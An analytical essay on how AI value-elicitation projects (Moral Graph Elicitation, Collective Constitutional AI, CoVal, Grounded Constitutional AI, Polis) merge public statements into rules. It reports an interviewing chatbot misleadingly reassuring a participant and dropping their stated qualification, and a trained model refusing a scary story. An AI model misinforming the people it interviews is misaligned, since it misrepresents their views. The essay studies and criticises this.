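For *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), Reimers, Schiller and colleagues collected 3,595 pairs of arguments on 28 topics and paid seven people to judge each pair. The judges could rate the two arguments as having no, some or high similarity, or say that one of them was off-topic or unintelligible. Six researchers who knew the field then judged a random sample of fifty pairs. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.47 when confusing "some" with "high" counted as half a mistake.

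An older collection covers three topics and uses a scale from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent). Its annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.60 for arguments about gay marriage to 0.74 for those about the death penalty.

In the 28-topic study, people judged whether two arguments addressed the same aspect of a topic, which is a looser question than whether they make the same rule. They counted a call for affordable internet access for everyone as similar to a warning about a network that works properly only for people who pay extra. As rules, the first would require affordable access and the second would forbid paid priority, and a government could do either without the other. People might agree more often on the stricter question, or they might agree less often because it requires closer reading.

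Reimers and colleagues also checked whether people's judgements form consistent groups. In 376 (21.9 per cent) of the 1,714 cases where people judged A similar to B and B similar to C, they judged A and C not to be similar. So the pattern in the medical example above is common in human judgements, as well as being a quirk of single linkage. An argument can contain two points, and each may match a different argument. Any method that puts every statement in exactly one group will sometimes separate statements that belong together or join ones that don't.

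To measure how much accuracy is lost when each statement can belong to only one group, the researchers split the seven judges of each pair into two panels and used one panel's judgements to predict the other's. The predictions for similar pairs scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. The score fell to 0.62 when the researchers forced the first panel's judgements into separate groups. Letting a statement belong to several groups avoids this loss. An organiser can also avoid it by splitting any statement that makes two demands into two statements before comparing them with others.

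One clear advantage experts have over embeddings is that they know what a statement implies. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked policy experts to arrange twenty statements at a time on a surface, with similar ones close together. Two experts arranged each set independently. The researchers then compared one statement with two others and checked which of the two each expert had placed closer to it. On a scale from chance to complete agreement, the best embedding models agreed with the experts 16 to 27 points less than the experts agreed with each other, which is roughly 8 to 13 more disagreements per hundred comparisons.

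In one Danish example, experts placed a complaint about heavy central regulation near "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law", because that law is a form of central regulation. The best model placed the complaint closer to a statement about inequality. The model also grouped deliberate manipulation using AI, biased AI and the difficulty of checking AI-generated text, which the experts kept separate because these problems have different causes and remedies.

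Even so, the experts' own groupings matched each other only modestly, scoring 0.33 on an index where identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. Each of the two studies had six experts, and five of the six in the Danish study worked at the same think tank, so a more varied panel might well have agreed less. A rule set merged by one team is therefore one of several that competent people could have produced from the same statements. If two people merged the statements independently and compared their groups, they would at least see which merges are contestable.

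### Written criteria and a live check with the author

Moral Graph Elicitation combines three of the four judges. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) to collect values from 500 Americans chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a boy who won't do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

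A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond. It asked about similar choices in the participant's life until it could write a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. The list is meant to make values comparable. If three people say "honesty", one may mean qualifying claims to fit the evidence, another wording things so that nobody misunderstands, and the third saying only what feels true to themselves. Each meaning gets its own card. In a talk also called *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, one of the researchers said the format makes it "very easy to distinguish" whether two people share a value.

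Merging took place while participants were still taking part. The project kept a pool of accepted cards, which started empty. When the chatbot finished an interview, it wrote a new card but didn't show it to the participant. Software looked for nearby cards in the pool by embedding, using only the lists and ignoring the titles. A language model then decided whether any of them was the same value. It could match two cards only if all four of these conditions held:

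1. A person told to follow one card's list would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person told to follow the other's.
2. The author of one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
3. Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
4. If the lists differed, both authors would see the difference as an oversight and would agree to the same correction.

If the model found a match, the participant saw the existing card and had to say how well it represented what they cared about. Otherwise, the new card joined the pool.

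The criteria are close to the strict test for rules, and the order of the steps is sensible. The embedding only proposes matches, so the language model can still reject an opposing card. If the embedding misses a card that has the same meaning in different words, a duplicate stays in the pool, but nobody's view is deleted. Checking every pair with a language model would avoid these duplicates too, and has become far cheaper since 2024. Whoever expresses a value first also sets the wording for everyone who expresses it later.

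The run ended with 85 values. Klingefjord and colleagues say that 97 per cent of participants, or 485 people, produced a card. If each contributed one, the process replaced about 400 cards with somebody else's. That is a lot of merging for criteria that require exactly the same focus. Either Americans agree on these questions more than their politics suggests, or the model applied the criteria loosely, or the chatbot had already described different people's views in similar terms.

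### The other 5 per cent

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merges afterwards, and 95 per cent felt that their merged value represented them well. The researchers believed they could raise this to 99 per cent. The 95 per cent result is the best direct evidence that merging can satisfy the people whose words it replaces, and few projects have asked those people what they think of the merges.

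The figure comes without the number of people who answered or any description of those who were dissatisfied. About 24 people felt badly represented if all 485 participants answered, or about 20 if only the 400 or so with replaced cards did. They could be scattered at random or make up most of a small group. If thirty participants shared an uncommon religious view, the overall result could still be 95 per cent even if two-thirds or more of them felt badly represented after merging. The project had participants' political affiliations and reported other survey answers by party, so it could at least have compared satisfaction with the merges by party.

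It's also unclear how much a "yes" means. Participants whose cards matched an existing one saw the existing card first, and couldn't compare it with the card written from their own interview. They could only judge whether it sounded right, and well-written statements of good values sound right to many people. Participants also approved of nearly everything else about the process, and 89 per cent considered their value's final position fair, including people whose value others had judged less wise than an alternative.

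There is some evidence on the other side. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account by the organisation behind the project, says participants could have the chatbot edit a card until they were satisfied. Participants also endorsed the cards more strongly than their own first answers. The interview may have helped them say what they meant, or the chatbot may have persuaded them. According to Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds", but the same chatbot conducts the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in a later stage, where participants read AI-written stories about people whose values change. They say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants.

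A fairer test would show participants three unlabelled cards: their own, the merged one, and a stranger's on the same subject. If 85 per cent accepted the stranger's card, a score of 95 per cent for the merged card would be much less impressive.

### "Only with fellow Christians"

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full. The participant, a Christian answering the abortion question, first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own experience, and the participant described a pregnancy scare in college and a later change of mind about abortion. The chatbot then presented a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

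The participant agreed, as long as the user was a Christian, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate the participant's faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but the participant still refused. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT, and the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked the participant and submitted the value, but the published card doesn't include the restriction to Christians.

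The chatbot's reassurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute explains that the project's goal was to find values for a single model that would work for people of every political group and culture, so a submitted card could affect conversations with anyone. The qualification was at risk even before merging, when the chatbot wrote the card. A Muslim participant who wanted help in following Islam could have received an identical card, and merging the two would have met all four criteria. The Christian participant would then count as a supporter of something they had called a violation of their faith.

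Many developers would, with good reason, reject a rule that helps only Christians to follow their religion. But if they rejected it openly, the participant would know that the project had understood the view and turned it down. Here the project, in effect, recorded the participant as holding a different view. The chatbot's design makes this more likely when someone's position really is a rule, with a definite limit on whom it covers. The chatbot looks for a personal value behind each rule or slogan, and the Meaning Alignment Institute admits that there isn't always one. In those cases, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. People who hold such positions are therefore at a disadvantage before anyone compares their card with another.

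### Hard pairs

Each judge has weaknesses. Embeddings mainly reflect wording and subject. A language model using the four criteria should detect differences in detail, if those details are still in the text it reads. Staff understand the statements but also want a short list. Authors know what they meant, but the answer can depend on which author an organiser asks. Someone who wrote a general rule may happily accept an exception they hadn't thought of, while the person who wrote the exception won't accept losing it.

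Two similar statements can also differ in their duty-bearer, the person or organisation that has to act. A rule set can instruct only the AI, so staff may be tempted to turn a demand on the company into a rule for its model. The table shows how the evidence suggests each judge would tend to rule on five invented pairs of statements.

| Pair | Project staff | Embedding, threshold 0.80 | Language model with the four criteria | The authors |
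|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation:** "The AI should discuss religion" / "The AI should not discuss religion" | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| **Scope:** "The AI should not give medical advice" / "The AI should not give medical advice to children" | Often the same, if the list has to be short | Same | Different | Different, at least to the author of the narrower rule |
| **Exception:** "The AI should keep what I say private" / "The AI should keep what I say private unless a child is in danger" | Divided | Same | Different, if the exception is still in the text | The first author may accept the exception; the second won't accept losing it |
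| **Different reason:** "Use simple words, because English is my second language" / "Use simple words, because I'm in a hurry" | Same | Uncertain; depends on how much of the text is about the reason | Different, if the reasons are still in the text | Probably the same, until they see an answer that suits only one of them |
| **Different duty-bearer:** "The AI should report threats of violence to the police" / "The company should report threats of violence to the police" | Often the same, after rewording as a rule for the AI | Same | Different | Different, if the organiser asks who should make the report |

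## Writing the merged rule: what two AI projects kept and dropped

Once an organiser has decided that several statements mean the same thing, someone has to write a single rule to replace them. The writer can keep one statement and discard the others, join them ("be clear" and "be concise" become "be clear and concise"), or write something more general, such as "communicate well". Joining statements keeps the details but makes the rule long, while a general rule is short because it leaves them out.

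Two AI projects have published enough of their participants' original words to show what happened to them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. People wrote its merged rules, mostly by joining statements together. For CoVal, a dataset OpenAI released in January 2026, a language model did much of the writing and people reviewed it.

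### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. People had submitted a lot of nonsense in trial runs without this requirement, but the requirement also excluded anyone who hadn't followed the subject. Moderation, selection by group-aware consensus, merging and rewording turned the participants' 1,127 statements into the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

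The moderators removed 852 statements, leaving 275. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the 2024 paper says how many were duplicates. Even if only a tenth were, that is about 85 statements, more than twice as many as the researchers later removed by merging. Three people did that merging and published a table of the results. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, and the paper has no comparable table of the duplicates removed in moderation. If one of those duplicates contained an exception that the surviving version lacked, that exception could not be selected.

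Moderators also rewrote statements where they could, to avoid deleting them. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", and the moderators changed this to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The final principle seems to be the one that asks for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The original would also have stopped a chatbot from helping someone harass a colleague. The first edit limited the rule to harassment of users, and the second made it depend on how users see the response, although nobody had merged the statement with another.

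Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of Anthropic's existing constitution and wanted the same number in the public version. They were using an unmodified training method and didn't know how well it would work with a very different list. Two people split the public's statements into separate ideas, and the researchers went down the ranking until they had 95, so more of the public's views would have been included if Anthropic's list had been longer.

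Counting ideas instead of statements protected some of the least popular views among those selected. The merge table lists 72 statements that were merged into 34 principles. If the other 41 principles each came from a single statement, about 113 statements made it past the cut-off. A limit of 95 statements would have excluded the 18 or so with the lowest scores, while keeping several versions of "be unbiased".

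### What happened to the words

The merge table has 16 groups of similar statements. The table below shows how some of them changed on the way to the final list, with changes made in merging listed separately from those made in rewording. Huang and colleagues don't link each merged statement to a principle, but these matches are fairly clear from the wording.

| Original statement | Wording in the final principle | What changed | Stage |
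|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should be fair" | "most fair and impartial" | Little; impartiality added | Merging |
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | "most oriented towards the good" | The duty moved from the people using the AI to the AI | Merging |
| "The AI should provide facts, and all possible solutions to questions" | "most grounded in facts" | The request for all possible solutions disappeared | Merging |
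| "AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" | A rule about desires became one about actions | Merging |
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately" | "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" | "Always" and "immediately" disappeared | Rewording |
| "The AI should never provide misinformation" | "least intended to provide misinformation" | A ban became a comparison, and covers only intended misinformation | Rewording |
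| "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference" | "discriminates on race or sexual preference" | Nothing lost; joined to rules on racism and sexism | Merging |

Merging "fair" into "fair and impartial" loses very little. A participant who thinks fairness can mean giving extra help to people who are worse off might object to "impartial", but probably few of the people who wrote or supported the shorter statement meant it that way.

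The participant who wanted AI to be used only as a tool for good was making a demand of its users. A rule set can't bind them, so the researchers had to change the statement. They could have asked for the response that is hardest to use for harm, much as another principle on the list prefers the response "least likely to be used for scams". The wording they chose, "oriented towards the good", is much vaguer and leaves the model to interpret what good means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a single rule about doing what is good for humanity worked surprisingly well, although more specific rules gave developers better control over particular behaviour. The researchers who ran it warned that a model's interpretation of such a rule depends on its training data and is likely to be culture-bound.

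The request for "all possible solutions" probably came from one person. It disappeared because the researchers merged the statement with two others about facts and accuracy, neither of which mentioned solutions. A similar idea survived in another principle on the list, which favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". Under that principle, a model should acknowledge that alternatives exist but doesn't have to list them.

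Several participants wrote about what an AI should want or know. Besides the statement about wishing to eradicate humans, one said that an AI should have no "ambition" to rule, and another that it should always know it is an AI. In the merged versions, the AI shouldn't try to rule and should identify itself as an AI. There was a practical case for these changes, because a feedback model compares the text of two answers and can't directly observe what the chatbot wants. But the merged versions leave out many people's worry that an AI might behave well while wanting something else.

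Some merged rules apply more widely than the originals did. One participant asked for balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum". The researchers combined this with two broader statements, and the resulting rule calls for balance on "all sides of a situation". Taken literally, that would require a chatbot to present the case that the moon landings were faked. But when asked, the model trained on the public's list said the landings were real and explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's own list declined to give a view. The public's list also has principles about facts and accuracy, which may have kept the broad rule from causing harm.

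When the researchers turned 72 statements into 34, they usually combined the wording of the originals, so they dropped fewer details than one might expect. For example, the rule against racism and sexism also includes sexual preference, which only one of its three source statements mentioned. They also split one statement that made two demands, using one in a rule about objectivity and the other in a rule about encouraging users to look at other sources.

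The three statements about disability became one principle favoring responses that are understanding, adaptable, accessible and flexible, keeping every quality participants had named. Anthropic's own list had nothing so specific. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues suggest the disability principle may be the reason. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, so it doesn't show whether disabled users found the answers more accessible.

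Merging reduced how often the disability principle came up in training, because the researchers merged some subjects more thoroughly than others. Disability went from three of about 113 statements to one of 75 principles, which halved its share. Honesty and accuracy went from 13 statements to eight principles, keeping nearly all of their share.

### How the template changed the rules

Rewording affected every statement, including the 41 or so that nobody merged. Many participants had written "never" or "should not", and the template turned these into "least". The training method requires a comparison because the feedback model has to choose one of two answers even when both are bad. But a participant who voted for a ban might not have voted for the comparison that replaced it.

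Under one of the unmerged principles, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". The original statement probably meant that an AI shouldn't frighten people. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this list refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. Leaving the statement unmerged preserved an unusual idea but may have applied it more broadly than its author wanted. Merging it with a statement about threats or aggression might have made its meaning clearer.

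Huang and colleagues considered a template that would have kept the participants' words unchanged by asking for the response most consistent with a quoted statement. They recognised that this would involve less editing but preferred the style of Anthropic's list because they knew it worked in training.

### Gaps in the merge table

The merge table is one of the few public records of this kind of work, but the preprint's version has several errors. The row labelled "Diversity" ends with a rule about accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. It should list three source statements, but it repeats the two from the next row, which are about asking users to clarify their questions. Readers therefore can't tell which participant mentioned which group, or whether someone mentioned a group that the rule leaves out.

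The row on honesty lists 12 statements, but the merged rules refer to 13. The references fit the list if one statement is missing from the fourth, fifth or sixth place. The merged rule for those three places says the AI should be "reliable, honest, and tell the truth". The list has separate statements about reliability and telling the truth, so the missing one was probably about honesty. An example in the paper's main text supports the idea that a statement is missing, because it pairs two statements that match only if everything after the gap moves down one place.

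Another row wrongly credits its merged rule, "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", to the first statement in the row. The wording is exactly that of the second, which the organisers wrote as one of 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on. The merged rule therefore keeps the organisers' wording and drops the public's version, which asked AI to help "the human" as much as possible. In this case the two mean almost the same thing.

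These look like copying mistakes, and they don't affect the principles. The project published its data, so the missing statements may be recoverable. But it is hard to tell a mistake in the table from a lost view, and the most serious mistake is in the row about accepting different kinds of people.

### What fell at the vote threshold

All the statements in the merge table had already passed the vote. The cut-off for group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two opinion groups' levels of agreement, was 0.723, so at least 72.3 per cent of each group had to agree. This round of merging therefore could not have removed a view that only a minority of voters supported. It removed details such as "all possible solutions" from popular statements, and those details were in the minority only in that few people had thought to write them.

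The known minority positions were left out because they did not meet the threshold. Huang and colleagues give four examples of statements with little support overall: that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should have emotion, and that it should be an ordained minister. They also give two statements that divided the opinion groups, one putting the common good above individual preferences or rights and the other putting personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

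Both statements in that pair were seed statements, so the organisers wrote the best-known example of a divisive view losing in this consultation. Merging the two into "The AI should balance the common good with individual liberty" might well have produced a rule that passed. That rule would have looked more inclusive but hidden the disagreement. Instead, both statements fell short of the threshold, and anyone can read what was rejected.

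Caputo, a legal scholar, criticises the project for relying on majority rule. He says it adopted the principles most voters preferred and set minority views aside, and that the result would govern the model even for users who disagreed with it. He points to sharp differences between the two groups, including over whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. He argues that protecting minorities is one of the main purposes of constitutional law and that a public constitution for AI should protect them too.

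He criticises selection and doesn't discuss merging. His criticism also misdescribes the vote. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, the larger group had 708 people and the smaller one 386. Under simple majority rule, the larger group could have passed any statement it liked. Under the project's rule, a statement with unanimous support in the larger group would still fail if only 70 per cent of the smaller group agreed. Each group could therefore block statements that the other favoured.

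Even so, Caputo is right that minority positions had no way onto the list. A veto lets a group block the other side's rules but not add its own, so it is little use to people who want an AI to do something that most others don't care about. Anyone who wanted a rule that the two groups didn't both support couldn't get it added, however many statements they submitted.

Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the results by demographic group, so it is unknown whether particular communities lost out. They wanted to protect privacy and avoid claiming that participants spoke for a whole group. They acknowledge that a demographic breakdown could help ensure that marginalised people are represented.

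The project's researchers merged similar statements to keep repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, and because they worried that a long, repetitive list might not work in training. Neither reason has much to do with minorities. Huang and colleagues saw the majority as the group most likely to lose from merging. In the 2023 announcement, they say that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and that they weren't sure they had made the right choice.

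### CoVal: from fifteen criteria to four

OpenAI's 2025 consultation on the Model Spec left no original rules to compare with the merged ones. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also asked the consultation's participants what a good answer should do or avoid, and published both the original criteria and a shortened set.

Each participant saw up to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating. The project therefore had no way to find out whether other participants would have liked an unusual idea. In a Polis consultation, they could have voted on it.

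The cleaned data cover 986 prompts, with an average of 15.4 criteria each. This is the full set. Language models and human reviewers turned it into a core set as follows:

1. Language models removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or not really criteria, such as "+1". This cleaning applied to both sets.
2. The process reworded criteria with negative ratings as positive instructions. "The model hints that those less-well off are lazy", which participants wanted answers to avoid, became an instruction not to imply this.
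3. It merged criteria that said the same thing and adjusted their scores. The published description doesn't give the formula.
4. It selected up to four criteria with the highest average ratings, provided that they were compatible and didn't repeat one another. About 95 per cent of prompts ended up with four, and the rest with two or three.

Merging therefore came before selection, the reverse of the order in Collective Constitutional AI. A criterion with weak support could be kept by being merged with a better-supported one, and a mistaken merge could affect which criteria were selected.

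The researchers score an answer against the full set by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 8 by its author alone has a weight of 8. One with an average rating of 6 from 16 people has a weight of 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Adding up the ratings instead would give the second criterion a weight of 96, twelve times that of the first. The fourth root reduces this advantage to one and a half times, which helps people whose ideas nobody else rated.

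The method gives less protection to a minority that disagrees with everyone else about the same criterion. If 12 people rate the criterion +6 and four rate it −10, the average is +2 and it counts for +4. The four objectors lower the criterion's value, but an answer still gains points for doing what they wanted it to avoid. If eight people give +8 and eight give −8, the criterion counts for nothing, although everybody felt strongly about it. Neither case involves merging text.

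The core set uses a simpler score, the share of its criteria that an answer meets. Each criterion in the set counts equally, and anything outside the set doesn't affect the score.

### Basic income and polygyny

One prompt asked whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their earnings, would help the US economy. The full set has 13 criteria for this prompt. The table shows which of these appear to be combined in the four core criteria, judging by their wording.

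| Core criterion, summarised | Likely sources in the full set | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cite statistics and research from real trials, including foreign ones | Four requests for data, examples or research | Little |
| Give thorough pros and cons so that users can decide for themselves | Two requests for both sides, and a criterion against one-sided answers | One source may have wanted the answer to reach a conclusion |
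| Don't imply that poorer people are lazy | One criterion with a negative rating | Reworded as an instruction |
| Discuss work incentives, including how a basic payment could preserve them | A general request to discuss incentives, and a specific proposal for a low payment | The proposal became an example |

In the last row, merging helped preserve a rare idea. Under one criterion, the model had to consider a payment that would keep people from starving without covering all their bills, so that they would still have a reason to work. This reads like a participant's personal conviction, and it was probably too specific to make a list of four on its own. Merging it with the general point about incentives kept it in the core set, although the model no longer has to consider it as a separate policy.

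The second row is more worrying because a participant who wanted an answer may now count as a supporter of not giving one. This participant wanted the response to set out the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion". If "its" refers to the response, they wanted the AI to reach a view after weighing the evidence. The wording is ambiguous, and only the participant could clarify it. The core criterion takes the word "thorough" from this participant but leaves the conclusion to the user, as another participant had asked.

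The core set also dropped a request for neutrality "unless there is overwhelming evidence" that basic income helps or harms the economy. It kept the request to let users decide. An AI following that request would stay neutral even if the evidence were overwhelming, which is the same difference that separated the twelve participants from the two in the earlier example about neutrality. The core set left out two more criteria, one asking for a short history of basic income and one asking the AI to stick to economics.

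The second prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. Its full set also has 13 criteria. Under the core set, a response should keep a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, give factual and cited economic advantages, mention how polygyny affects gender equality, and use simple analogies.

The core criterion about gender equality seems to combine two participants' concerns. One criterion required the AI to assess benefits and harms for women, and another required it to point out "patriarchal power dynamics" and possible drawbacks. The core version only requires the AI to mention the effect on equality, so an answer that described polygyny as good for women and said nothing about the drawbacks would pass.

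The full set also contains a direct conflict. One criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context when explaining why people in rural Senegal accept polygyny. Neither is in the core set. An answer without any religious context is what one side wanted, so leaving out both criteria treats the two sides equally only on paper. The same thing happened with a prompt from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women. Some participants wanted a clear moral objection and others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The core set includes neither request, though it does include challenging sexist stereotypes.

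The check for compatibility wasn't very strict either. In the case of a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion is that the AI keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, and another is that it affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The second is a moral opinion, though one many people share, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to call it neutral.

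Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool", because it favours the strongest signals in the data. Partly for this reason, they also released the full set. They describe both sets as research tools for studying disagreement and don't present either as rules that OpenAI's models should follow.

### Why a good match with the crowd says little about minorities

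Hitzig and colleagues tested both sets in a second study, with 982 people and 140 of the prompts. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt. The researchers averaged these rankings into one order for the whole crowd and counted how many pairs of answers the criteria put in the same order. The full set matched the crowd on 75 per cent of pairs and the core set on 76 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Dropping about three-quarters of the criteria therefore did not reduce agreement with the crowd's order.

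That is good evidence that the core set captures what the crowd as a whole prefers. It can't show whether a minority lost anything, because the crowd's average ranking barely reflects what the minority wanted. Suppose 90 people prefer answer A, and 10 prefer answer B because it includes some religious context. The crowd ranks A above B. A set of criteria that ignores religion will match that ranking, and so will a set that gives religion a small weight. Both get full marks, although only the second keeps the 10 people's reason for preferring B. If it gave religion enough weight to put B first, its score would fall.

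The choice of answers made a loss even harder to see. All three were versions of the answer that the crowd had ranked highest in the first study: the original, a rewrite based on the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. An answer that mainly appealed to a minority was unlikely to be among them.

In the first study, the four answers to each prompt came from a model imitating different points of view. The full set did slightly better there, matching the crowd on 61 per cent of pairs against 58 per cent for the core set. With six pairs per prompt, that is about one extra match for every five or six prompts. This may mean that the dropped criteria matter more when the answers really differ. But the same people had written the criteria after seeing those answers, and the gap is so small that it could be due to chance.

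Scores for individual participants would be more informative. Both sets predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time on average, but the core set could still do no better than guessing for some group of participants. OpenAI has the data to compare people whose criteria were kept with people whose criteria were dropped, and Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups when opinion is split. Their published results separate returning participants from new ones but do not separate people by their views.

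### Telling a model to leave out the details

Grounded Constitutional AI, a newer method proposed in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), builds generalisation into its instructions. It draws on two existing datasets. In one, people explained why they preferred one AI answer to another. In the other, people described in their own words how an AI should behave.

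A language model first splits these texts into separate principles, and software groups similar ones by their embeddings. The software then picks the five principles closest to each group's average embedding, and a language model summarises them as one rule. This summary should represent the group better than the single principle that the older method of Findeis and colleagues keeps at random, but the most unusual principles in a large group cannot influence its wording.

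The prompt tells the model to capture the general idea "without enumerating every detail" and not to highlight contextual details. Bell and colleagues had tried summarising whole groups, but the model sometimes produced very long principles that listed everything. These were awkward to use, but they contained the exceptions and special cases that the shorter summaries leave out.

The selection step also favours common ideas. For principles based on people's choices between answers, the score is the number of choices the principle predicts correctly, divided by the number of relevant choices plus nine. A principle that correctly predicts all six of its relevant choices scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. One that correctly predicts 360 out of 600 scores 360/609, or 59 per cent. The extra nine makes it harder for a principle to score well by luck, but it also puts any rule for an unusual situation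 at a disadvantage.

For principles based on people's general descriptions, the method prefers groups whose members have very similar embeddings, treating this similarity as a sign of consensus. This favors simple ideas like "be respectful", which people express in almost the same words, over more complicated ones, where people who agree may look as though they disagree because each explains the idea differently. The method is meant to represent different groups fairly when it first sorts these descriptions, but it assumes that each group should contain at least three principles, so one or two people with a distinctive view are unlikely to get their own group.

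The published example has ten principles, including "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards" and "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner". None mentions privacy, although Bell and colleagues quote a survey response that puts user privacy among the most important principles. They kept the list to ten to make it easier to evaluate, but suggest using more in practice.

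Of 51 participants who compared the whole list with one made by the older method, 41 preferred it for their own use, and many mentioned factual accuracy, safety or fairness. The older method's list was almost entirely about style and clarity, so the comparison mostly shows that people want an AI's rules to cover ethics. Another 50 participants rated principles from both lists one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set. A general rule is easy to approve of when it appears alone, and people may notice that a subject is missing only when they can compare whole lists.

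Bell and colleagues treat their principles as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify, because none of those people has seen the sentences that were scored. Nor have they seen the merged rules in Collective Constitutional AI and CoVal. None of the three projects reports asking the people who wrote the original statements whether the new wording still expressed what they meant.

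## Selecting by consensus, and asking AI to write the consensus

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI did at least vote on the original statements. Under group-aware consensus, a statement's chance of being selected depended on how many people disliked it and whether the software had put those people in the same opinion group.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis places participants on its map by principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of statements that most separates participants' votes, and each person's score on that combination is their first coordinate. The second coordinate comes from the combination that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences. If people who want an AI to put marginalised communities first also tend to reject statements about individual liberty, both subjects will strongly influence the first coordinate. A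 statement that divides people in a way unrelated to their votes on other statements has little influence on the map, even if people on each side care deeply about it.

The software then sorts people into groups by k-means clustering:

1. It places a chosen number of centre points on the map.
2. It assigns each participant to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
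4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

Small and colleagues choose the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. During a consultation, the software changes the number of groups only when a new number has come out best four times in a row. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that created Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect these groups.

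### The score and the cut-off

For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each opinion group that agrees, then multiplies the shares together. The estimate is (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2), which gives one half when nobody has voted. Huang and colleagues had two groups and used a cut-off of 0.723. The table applies that cut-off to invented statements, without the small correction for low vote counts.

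| Situation | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group has doubts | 95% | 70% | 0.665 | Fails |
| A few people in each group object | 92% | 90% | 0.828 | Passes |
| Both groups moderately in favour | 75% | 75% | 0.563 | Fails |
| Hardly anyone objects, but many pass | 60% | 60% | 0.360 | Fails |

In the first row, if group A had 708 members and group B 386, as in the project's own data, the statement would fail even though 86 per cent of participants supported it. If everyone in group A agreed, 107 people in group B, a tenth of all participants, could block a statement by not agreeing with it. But if the same 107 people were split between the groups in proportion to group size, about 90 per cent of each group would agree, and the statement would pass with a score of 0.81.

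The 8 per cent of group A who object in the second row are about 57 people, and they can't block the statement. If the software had put them in a third group of their own, and none of them agreed, the score would have been close to zero. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the measure as letting "even a single small group united in opposition" stop a statement, but this is true only of groups the software has found.

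The last row shows a problem for people with unusual needs. Polis counts a pass as a vote, so passing lowers a statement's score as much as disagreeing does. Suppose a blind participant submits a statement asking the AI to label the headings in its answers so that a screen reader can find them. If 60 per cent of each group agree, 2 per cent disagree, and 38 per cent pass because they don't know what a screen reader needs, the statement scores 0.36 and fails because of the passes.

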